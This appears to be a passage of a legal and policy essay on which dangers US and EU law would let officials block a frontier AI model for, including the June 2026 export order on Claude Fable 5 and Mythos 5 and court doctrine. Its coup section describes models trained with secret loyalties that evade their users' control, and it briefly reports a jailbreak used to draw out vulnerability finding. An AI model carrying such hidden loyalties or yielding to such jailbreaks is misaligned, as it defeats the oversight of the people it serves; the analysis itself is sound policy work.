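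The EU has the clearest ground for blocking a persuasive model, because its Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a risk. But a developer could cite the experiments to argue that the risk may not be specific to the most capable models. If AI persuades better mainly because it writes faster and at greater length, older and cheaper models may have much of the same advantage.

It is hard to tell whether the American omission is deliberate. The EU's Code was public a year before the FRONTIER Act, so the Act's drafters had an example to follow, but they may simply have kept California's list.

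Rules for political campaigns would suit this danger better than a block on a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers medical questions. A labelling rule might achieve little, because research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that messages were no less persuasive when people knew they came from AI. Experiments better support a cap on the length and speed of a chatbot's political messages, though a campaign could avoid it by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

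### Psychological dependence

Some harms grow so slowly that no incident ever happens. Take a companion chatbot with 20 million users, built on a frontier model. Most users are fine, but some withdraw from friends and family and come to rely on the chatbot. If this led to one additional suicide a year for every 100,000 users, there would be 200 deaths a year. (These numbers are invented.)

The total is well above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50, but the deaths happen separately, at different times and places, and each has its own causes. None of the listed pathways fits either. The model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and encouraging users to depend on it is not murder or assault. Researchers could show the model's contribution only statistically, by comparing users with similar people who did not use it. Imminence is also a strange test here, because the risk is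 present every day and never becomes more pressing.

Neither of Anthropic's versions covers this case. The EU's definition could cover it, as in the earlier example of the teenagers, provided the harm depends on abilities that only the most capable models have.

This omission looks the most deliberate, because the July text expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from AI, including laws on age checks, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm. The drafters evidently considered these harms and left them to the states.

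The July text overrides state laws that make developers report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state law requiring reports of every suicide linked to a chatbot might therefore be valid for users under 18 but invalid for adults. Trahan's rewrite was to leave stricter state laws in force, which may have removed this problem.

Federal regulators would also keep some power under the FRONTIER Act. Emergency orders would be the only federal way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but agencies could still act for other reasons. For example, the Federal Trade Commission could use consumer-protection law against a chatbot that exploited lonely people. Anthropic's draft reportedly bans action by other agencies, which might rule that out. Leaving a danger off the list could therefore matter much more under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act.

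Dependence on a chatbot probably has more to do with the product than the underlying model. A company can change the chatbot's personality, limit how long people use it or direct them to help, and lawsuits or consumer regulators can push the company to do so. Blocking the model would also stop programmers and hospitals from using it for other purposes.

### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who wants to seize power in a modern state needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials, and their refusal has stopped coups before. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. They worried that leaders could deploy AI systems loyal only to them, that someone could build secret loyalties into a model, and that a small group could have sole access to the best AI. Their argument is about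 what future systems could do and doesn't rest on tests of current models.

The FRONTIER Act would treat a coup differently depending on how it happened. If autonomous drones killed 60 protesters without meaningful human oversight, the conduct would be comparable to murder and would meet the Act's minimum threshold. If soldiers closely directed the drones, the coup would not qualify on that ground.

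Secret loyalties are a harder case. Suppose the head of an AI company trains a model to obey him in a crisis, then sells it to the defence ministry. The model evades the control of its user, the ministry, but not that of its developer, whose chief executive controls it. The FRONTIER Act covers evasion of a user's control. The reported wording of Anthropic's draft mentions only the developer's controls, so read literally, it would miss this model.

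Even then, a coup might not meet the severity floor. If the army's systems stopped carrying out the elected government's orders, the coup might kill nobody and damage nothing. An official could argue that coups often turn violent, and that a material risk of 51 deaths or serious injuries is enough. That argument is reasonable, and perhaps the best available, but it bases the government's case on bloodshed rather than the loss of constitutional government. A ground for blocking is much easier to establish under the EU's definition, which includes public security and fundamental rights. However, the AI Act does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security use, and a coup might well involve those.

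Nothing in the American texts indicates that their drafters considered coups. They did think about government use of AI, since the FRONTIER Act excludes the federal government's lawful activity. That exclusion should not protect an unlawful seizure of power, but under the bill the first person to decide whether a seizure is unlawful would be the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss. A blocking power is therefore close to useless against a president, though it might work against a company's chief executive.

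This danger needs remedies that do not depend on one official. Outside auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties before a government buys it. Legislatures could require that military systems refuse unlawful orders and that no single person control them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended similar measures.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one. Proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, which could cause deadly infections and spread with few natural enemies. They thought creating one was at least a decade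 away and would need major technical advances.

If a model provided some of those advances, the harm could meet the severity floor, since one release of mirror bacteria could kill millions. The difficulty is that the FRONTIER Act does not define "weapon". A terrorist who makes mirror bacteria is making a weapon, but a chemist who hopes to use them to manufacture medicines is not, even though an accident in her laboratory could be just as deadly. A court might borrow this distinction from federal criminal law on biological weapons, which excludes agents that people hold for bona fide research or other peaceful purposes.

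If a model is on general release, the government can point out that some users may be malicious and that help that works for the chemist also works for them. The weapons pathway should then apply, as long as the help is not already publicly available. The pathway would be much harder to apply to a model that a company offers only to vetted laboratories, even though an accident there might be the greater risk. Anthropic's framework covers catastrophic risks "related to" biological weapons, which gives an evaluator a little more discretion, but its draft bill reportedly requires the creation or release of a weapon.

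An order could also fail if the harm itself must be imminent, because years of laboratory work would still remain. The EU should have less trouble with either point, since its definition covers public health and doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

This gap looks accidental. The drafters wanted to cover biological catastrophe and used the usual word for it. But AI is only one possible source of help with this work, so limiting research funding and the sale of mirror-image molecules would address the danger more directly than blocking a model. Developers could also train their models to refuse to help.

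### What would bring each case within the law

| Case | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | EU AI Act | Main gap in the US texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Not for the damage done; possibly for the risk of a larger attack | Only if an evaluation finds significant catastrophic risk | As under the FRONTIER Act, before a judge | Yes, unless the research exemption applies | Too little harm |
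| Automated AI R&D | Only through a successor that does something on the list | Yes, if it significantly worsens a listed risk | Only through a listed danger | Probably, after an evaluation | No pathway |
| Political persuasion | No | No | No | Possibly | No pathway, and no harm that the floor counts |
| Psychological dependence | No | No | No | Possibly | No pathway, and harm spread over time |
| AI-enabled coup | Only if it is likely to be violent or very destructive | Only through cyberattack or loss of control | Same, and a hidden loyalty to the developer may not count | Probably, except for purely military systems | Too little harm of the kind that counts |
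| Mirror bacteria | Probably for general release; doubtful for vetted laboratories | Probably | Doubtful if the purpose is peaceful | Probably | No pathway without a "weapon" |

Congress could fix the mirror-bacteria gap by adding a few words about dangerous biological agents to the weapons pathway. Automated R&D would need more careful drafting. If Congress added it to the FRONTIER Act's list, the deaths or damage would have to come from an incident in which a model was doing AI research, but a successor model is more likely to cause the disaster months later. Anthropic's June wording, which treats the research as something that worsens other dangers, is a better template.

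To cover persuasion and bloodless coups, Congress would have to count harm to elections or constitutional government, which has no obvious unit of measurement. Covering dependence would require a new pathway and an exception to the single-incident test. Covering the Hugging Face breach would require only a lower severity floor, but a floor low enough to include that breach would also include many ordinary corporate hacks if an autonomous frontier model carried them out.

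## The case for narrow grounds

People who want a short list of grounds usually admit that it will miss some dangers. They accept this because they expect officials to misuse a wider power, think developers and investors need to know what could stop a release, or want the government to act only on measurable risks. The misuse argument has had the most attention in 2026, mainly because of an order the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June.

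### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general release with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went only to selected customers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

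Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
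- an export regulation for cases where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were a stretch. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and companies had long relied on three BIS opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the second ground concerns a defined set of countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

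Accounts differ on whom the order covered. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as removing the public's access. The order had that effect but did not require it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Under the export rules, citizens and lawful residents are not foreign nationals, so the order did not cover Americans using Fable 5. They lost access anyway because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice and switched off both models for everybody.

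Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, but said it had received only verbal evidence of one. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic wanted the government to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

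The administration says Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order at a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office. He also said the letter, unlike a licence application, had not needed review by other departments. Mayer Brown criticises the legal theory but thinks the fear of foreign military intelligence using these models had some factual basis, given their reported hacking abilities.

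Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign staff, but he kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, ending restrictions that had lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, says Fable 5 came back with new guardrails that pass more requests to weaker models.

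### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic had already had one dispute with the administration that year before the June order. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The designation bars Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Anthropic can still sell it to everyone else.

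At a hearing on 30 July, a Justice Department lawyer argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to inspect it but cannot inspect an AI model in the same way, so it has to trust the supplier, who could slip a new restriction into any update (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). This is a sensible worry for an army, though Anthropic's lawyer replied that it applies equally to every frontier developer.

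Hegseth had relied on two statutes for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with conflicting results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of the statutes. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. She also noted that, days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology.

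On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority found that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the designation.

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes, which National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares. The statute in the California case requires a risk that "an adversary" will commit sabotage or subversion, and Lin held that openly enforcing contract terms is neither. The statute in the Washington case applies to "any person" and lists sabotage, the malicious addition of unwanted functions and the extraction of data, ending with "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that, given the earlier terms, the manipulation must also be malicious. The majority disagreed and held that training Claude to refuse certain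 tasks counts as manipulating it.

"Or otherwise manipulate" resembles the residual clauses described earlier, and here the court did not use the preceding words to narrow it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether, on this reading, a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills is also a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

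The designation upheld in Washington still stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public by early December.

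### The argument from misuse

The misuse argument has four premises:

1. Some officials will use a blocking power to punish companies or opinions they dislike.
2. A broad ground makes this easy, because an official can nearly always find a respectable reason that fits it.
3. A closed list makes it harder, because the official has to show facts about a named danger.
4. Preventing such abuse is worth more than stopping the unlisted dangers that a broad ground would reach.

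Writers who agree on little else accept the first premise. Londoño expects any power to approve models to bring "regulatory capture, politicization, and legal uncertainty", and says that the Food and Drug Administration has sometimes imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. The Center for American Progress, which is on the left, cites the administration's record of going after its critics. It adds that secret decisions about early access could help one party before an election if officials treated the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a "trusted partner".

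Lin's ruling is the best evidence for this premise, although the appeals court read the government's motives differently. The June order is weaker evidence. Only Anthropic received a letter, even though other companies had models with advanced hacking abilities. In another Cato article, *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) argues that the government should treat like cases alike and so should have written to the other companies too.

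But on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch only on 8 July. This suggests that officials were worried about hacking in general. Despite its criticism, the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate". The June order is good evidence of haste and secrecy, but it doesn't establish that the government meant to punish Anthropic.

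The supply-chain cases support the second premise. One court had to apply the word "adversary", while the other had to apply the broader terms "any person" and "manipulate". The government won under the broader terms. The two courts also disagreed about the facts, so the wording doesn't fully explain the government's win.

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. Cyberattacks are on nearly every list, and every leading model is now good at hacking, so an official who wants to hurt a particular company will usually have a listed danger to cite. Suppose five companies sell models with equal hacking ability and the president dislikes one of them. A closed list allows the president to act against all five or only that one. It also doesn't prevent favouritism, since an official can choose not to block a friendly company's dangerous model.

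A defender of closed lists can answer that a list at least rules out some pretexts. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could block a model because its answers were too left-wing or because it might put people out of work. This protects opinions much more than it protects companies.

The fourth premise compares two kinds of mistake, and nobody has good figures for either. Suppose a broad ground would lead to one abusive block every ten years, costing $5 billion, but would also prevent an unlisted disaster that has a 1% chance of happening in that time and would cost $500 billion. The expected cost of each mistake is then $5 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 2%, the broad ground is better, and if it is 0.5%, the closed list is better. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the damage to free speech and fair elections, which many supporters of narrow grounds care about most.

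### Would a closed list have prevented the June order?

Limiting the grounds to listed risks would probably not have prevented the June restrictions on Fable 5. The government was apparently concerned that people could get around the model's safeguards and use it for hacking, which is a listed danger in the FRONTIER Act and in both of Anthropic's versions. A provisional order under the Act can last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June restrictions did.

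The Act's other conditions would have helped Anthropic more than the list. The company could have argued that a few minor, known flaws would cause far less than $1 billion in damage, and that help already available from other models adds nothing material. The government would have answered that the jailbreak mattered because of what else it might unlock. Anthropic would have had the stronger argument on the public evidence, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and a court might not have ruled within 18 days.

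A new list would also have left the export laws in place. Since the FRONTIER Act lets agencies act for reasons other than an imminent catastrophic risk, Lutnick could have said that he was keeping the models from foreign military intelligence. Anthropic's October draft reportedly bans other agencies from acting, which would prevent this.

One of the grounds Lutnick cited was already quite narrow. The regulation on military intelligence names particular users and countries, but the department applied it to foreign nationals from every country, including Canadians and Anthropic's own staff. The narrow wording did not restrain Lutnick in June, because he did not have to publish his reasons, show his evidence or persuade anyone else first. Evidence rules and quick review by a judge would have addressed this more directly than a shorter list of grounds.

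The main advocates of narrow grounds seem to think that the regulator needs other limits too. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the power to block models "scoped to the above four specific risks", the same four as in Anthropic's framework, and also asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Londoño wants "a clear set of parameters that apply only to significant risks", together with constitutional checks on the regulator.

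A closed list would still have helped in one way, because an order under such a law has to name the danger. Anthropic had to work out for itself what the June letter was about.

### The argument from predictability

Companies commit billions of dollars to a frontier model long before they can release it. They can plan sensibly only if they know at that stage what could stop the release. On this argument, the law should use a closed list, because companies can learn the possible grounds from it but not from a catch-all clause.

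Suppose a model costs $5 billion to build and would be worthless if the government blocked it. If investors think the chance of a block is 2%, the model must earn about $5.1 billion if released for them to break even on average (5 ÷ 0.98). If they think the chance is 20%, it must earn $6.25 billion (5 ÷ 0.80), and some projects will no longer be worth starting. Customers have a similar problem on a smaller scale. After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check which of their internal tools and sales platforms relied on the two models, since some might rely on them indirectly.

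Frazier says the rule of law requires "prospectivity", meaning that people can learn the rules in time to follow them. He says almost nobody expected export controls to be used this way, although a few scholars had raised the possibility. Londoño complains that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release".

His complaint is about the standard a model has to meet, and a closed list may not supply one. Everybody in the industry knew by June that the government was worried about hacking. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. But the company didn't know how much resistance to jailbreaks would be enough. A law that only listed "cyberattacks" would have left it just as uncertain, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't settle the matter either, because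 it doesn't define "material".

Even a broad ground can become fairly predictable if the agency publishes what it looks for. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and add them to an existing export category, so that every developer would know the threshold. The break-even calculation also depends on how often officials block models, regardless of the statute's wording. Investors might prefer a broad power that officials rarely use to a narrow one used every year.

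The best argument for a closed list over agency guidance is that an agency can change its guidance much faster than Congress can change a statute. A company that starts training a model under one Secretary may release it under another, and a closed list would still apply while the guidance might not. Even if the standards under the list are vague, it has some value because the company can rule out whole subjects. For example, the company doesn't have to prepare for an official who would block its model for being bad for the labour market.

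Some officials may also find uncertainty useful. Under the June executive order, developers submit models for testing voluntarily. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stay outside the process, and that companies now know this. A company that knew exactly what the government could block would have less reason to volunteer. The uncertainty may therefore be good for testing, but it is close to what Londoño means by "a licensing system in disguise".

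### The argument from testability

The argument from testability is about evidence:

1. The government should block a model only on evidence that it is dangerous.
2. Evidence requires a test that the model could either pass or fail.
3. Such tests exist for a few dangers, but not for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.
4. A blocking power should therefore cover only those few.

Under the second premise, developers would not have to prove something impossible. A company can show, within the limits of a test, that its model failed to break into a well-defended network, but it can't show that the model poses no "systemic risk" of any kind, because there would always be another possibility to check.

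Amodei uses a version of this argument to explain why his company, Anthropic, changed its position. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed laws would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose what they were doing. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, and he compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly.

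Lyons (2026) takes the argument further in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are "bounded and measurable", whereas a language model can behave in unexpected ways across an almost unlimited range of uses. He concludes that government approval would give "at most a false sense of security". Supporters of narrow grounds can't always rely on Lyons, because his reasoning also counts against blocking a model over cyber risk. He would rely on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits after harm occurs. A lawsuit may come too late to be much use after a disaster on the scale these bills describe.

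The argument fails mainly because the dangers on the lists are not the same as the dangers that can be tested. Amodei's list includes loss of control and automated R&D, although, as Khan pointed out, there are no agreed tests for them. Political persuasion is on none of the American lists, yet Hackenburg and colleagues measured it in controlled experiments, while the largest laboratory trial of biological uplift was inconclusive about whether AI helped or hurt. If testability decided what went on the lists, there would be a stronger case for including persuasion than for some of the current items.

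A supporter could reply that a risk must be testable to be listed, but that testability alone isn't enough, and that persuasion is left off because it doesn't kill people directly. This is reasonable, but it rests on the severity of the harm. It also doesn't justify listing loss of control, which is included because people fear it, even though the tests for it are poor.

Amodei raises another objection in a footnote. He says he learned from Anthropic's own safety policies that, with a fixed list of requirements, the least important items can take up 95% of the effort, while "some of the biggest sources of risk weren't anticipated in our list at all". He is writing about safety requirements, but a list of grounds for blocking a model can have the same problems. He adds that legislation is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

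His answer is to write laws for the dangers that are visible today and prepare to respond faster to new ones. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly Congress can add a new danger to the list once it can be tested for. Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the past four years AI models went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If both statements are right, a danger that testers discover in 2027 might not become a ground for blocking a model until 2030.

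Congress could keep the good part of the argument without a closed list by allowing a block over any severe danger that independent testers can demonstrate in repeated tests. This would meet the first two premises, but it would not satisfy someone who supports a short list to keep officials from misusing the power to block, because it would give them more dangers to choose from.

### Anthropic's own interest

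Anthropic is a leading advocate of narrow grounds and a party to both disputes, so it has a lot to gain if Congress limits what officials may do to it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026 at a target valuation of $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. At that valuation, even slightly reducing the risk of another sudden shutdown could be worth billions of dollars to shareholders.

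Lyons also suspects that large AI companies welcome licensing because they can afford it and start-ups can't. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, partly answers this. Its rules would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, so most start-ups would be exempt. It also proposes fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue, which would apply to Anthropic too.

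Anthropic's interest matters more for the facts of the June order than for the arguments. Readers can check the arguments' premises for themselves, but the claim that the jailbreak was narrow and harmless comes mainly from Anthropic, and Frazier relied partly on the company's statement when he criticised the government. He also cites a security executive, Katie Moussouris, whose view gives Anthropic's account some independent support. She thought the information Fable 5 gave was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

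The company preferred precise laws before either dispute began. In 2024 Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047, the California bill with a residual clause. He says he had mixed feelings about the bill because a law written too early could target the wrong risks.

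## Would US courts uphold a broad ground?

A broad ground would also have to hold up in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a term that rests on the closed list described earlier. A hypothetical law with identical procedures could differ only in its wording, letting the Secretary do the same to any model that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public interest".

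A developer could make four arguments against the second clause: that Congress gave away too much of its power, that the clause doesn't clearly authorise the order in question, that nobody could have known in advance what the clause prohibited, and that it lets an official decide who may speak. Courts would probably reject the first argument and take the last most seriously.

### Can Congress give an official this much discretion?

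The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, so Congress can't tell an official to do whatever seems best. It must supply an "intelligible principle", a standard that guides the official and lets a court check whether the official followed it. This rule, the nondelegation doctrine, is very easy to satisfy. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

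In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a standard almost the same as the hypothetical clause. The law told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license radio stations as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court unanimously upheld a close match to the closed clause, a federal drug law that lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety".

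The radio case is a slightly weaker precedent than it looks, because the justices took the meaning of "public interest" from the rest of the statute and from the practical problem of sharing out a limited number of frequencies. A court would have less context for interpreting the hypothetical clause if it stood alone in a two-page AI law. Congress could fix this by stating the law's purpose and a few factors for the Secretary to weigh.

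In June 2025 the Court declined to tighten the doctrine. It upheld, by 6 to 3, a scheme in which the FCC collects a charge from telephone companies to subsidise service and a private company helps to calculate it. Congress had "sufficiently guided and constrained" the FCC, as SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* summarises the holding. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately to support the existing test for executive-branch agencies, with a caveat about other agencies, according to The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change*. The Commerce Department is in the executive branch, so his caveat would not count against either clause.

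The Court also accepted the private company's role because the company only gave advice and the FCC made the decisions. The FRONTIER Act's use of private auditors should be upheld for the same reason. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the Secretary then decides. A law that let auditors block a model would be much harder to defend, whatever its grounds for blocking.

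A court that upholds a broad clause may still read it narrowly. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out that Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in the FCC case read the agency's powers as quite limited. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the Court's interest in nondelegation is fading because it now has two other doctrines that address the same concern.

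### Does the clause clearly authorise the order?

The first of those doctrines comes from *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The second, the major questions doctrine, requires an official who claims a power of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress.

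The second doctrine mainly limits officials who stretch old laws. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have "no doubt" that a scheme for approving AI models would raise a major question. They conclude that Congress must pass a new statute because no agency now has the power to run such a scheme. A statute with either sample clause would meet that need because it would expressly let the Secretary suspend a model.

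#### The tariff ruling

The Supreme Court applied these ideas to emergency powers in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports to deal with an unusual foreign threat. Trump had used it to put tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The justices ruled 6 to 3 that the Act does not authorise any tariffs.

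Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains that the six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts quoted an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Kagan and the other two thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The passage on emergency statutes therefore had only three votes, although a majority had already rejected a similar argument in the 2023 student loan case.

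The ruling gives only limited guidance on using IEEPA against an AI model. The justices in the majority all reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the Act does not mention taxes. The Act does mention power to "block" and "prohibit" transactions, and the Court declined to define the limits of the Act's other powers. A president who barred foreigners from buying a model would therefore have a better textual argument than one who taxed it. But the Act deals with threats that come mostly from abroad and with property in which a foreigner has an interest, so it is poorly suited to blocking a model that an American company sells to Americans.

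Roberts's description of how Congress normally grants a large power is more useful to someone drafting a new AI law. One tariff law has a 15% cap and a 150-day limit, and another requires an investigation, public hearings and a report first. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have similar limits. A final order needs written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes new findings. If Congress attached the same limits to a public-interest clause, they would help persuade a court that it had granted the power deliberately.

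#### Using a new power for something unexpected

A court can still use the major questions doctrine to limit what an official does under a broad clause. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had express power to set emission standards based on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that this power didn't let the agency push the whole country away from coal.

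Suppose the Secretary used the hypothetical clause to suspend every model that can replace office workers until Congress decides what to do about unemployment. The words "public interest" could cover this, but a court could well doubt that Congress meant such general words to let the Commerce Secretary decide the future of office work. The earlier major questions Roberts cited in his tariff opinion ranged from billions of dollars in compliance costs to $430 billion in student debt, and this order would be near the top of that range or above it.

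An order against one model with dangerous hacking abilities would be legally safer, because the statute is meant to stop dangerous products. The broad clause is most vulnerable when an official uses it against a large and unfamiliar danger, which is what its supporters most want it for. The tariff dissenters, Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, might not help the Secretary either. They wanted an exception for foreign affairs, but all three had applied the doctrine in domestic cases.

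#### When vague words help the official

*Loper Bright* might unexpectedly give a Secretary more freedom in court under the vaguer clause. Whether a model that misreads an instruction is "evading control" is a question about what words mean, so a judge would decide it without deferring to the Secretary. Deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" is more a matter of judgment. The Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for example with the word "appropriate", and that judges should then only enforce the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly.

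The developer could still argue that an order was "arbitrary and capricious". As Mark and Scher explain, an agency acts this way if it ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or relies on factors that Congress did not intend. The first two failings are equally easy to prove under either clause, but the third is much easier to prove under the closed list. If the Secretary blocked a model partly because its answers were unpatriotic, that reason would plainly fall outside the FRONTIER Act's list, but under a catch-all clause a government lawyer could try to defend it as a matter of public interest.

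### Could a developer know what was prohibited?

The Constitution's guarantee of due process invalidates a law if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it prohibits, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it however they like. Courts apply this test more strictly to criminal laws than to business regulations, because a company can hire lawyers and ask the regulator what a rule means.

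Both sample clauses should survive *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a precedent that looks bad for catch-all clauses. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down the residual clause of a sentencing law, which covered any crime that "otherwise" involved a serious potential risk of injury. The Court objected that judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. It added that it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. Both sample clauses concern a particular model and its safeguards, although a block before release does require some guessing about what users will do.

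How a law imposes penalties matters more than how it words its ground. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives penalizes only violations of an order. A company can face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order can face up to ten years in prison. The order must describe the dangerous conduct and, where a correction is possible, what the developer could do about it, so anyone who risks a penalty already knows what the government wants. If a law with the broad clause worked the same way, most of the vagueness objection would disappear.

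The objection would apply again if the law fined a company, without a prior order, for having released a model that posed an "unacceptable risk". In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court threw out the FCC's findings against two networks over brief swearing and nudity because the agency had changed its policy only after the broadcasts. An AI company could make the same complaint if a new Secretary found an old release unacceptable.

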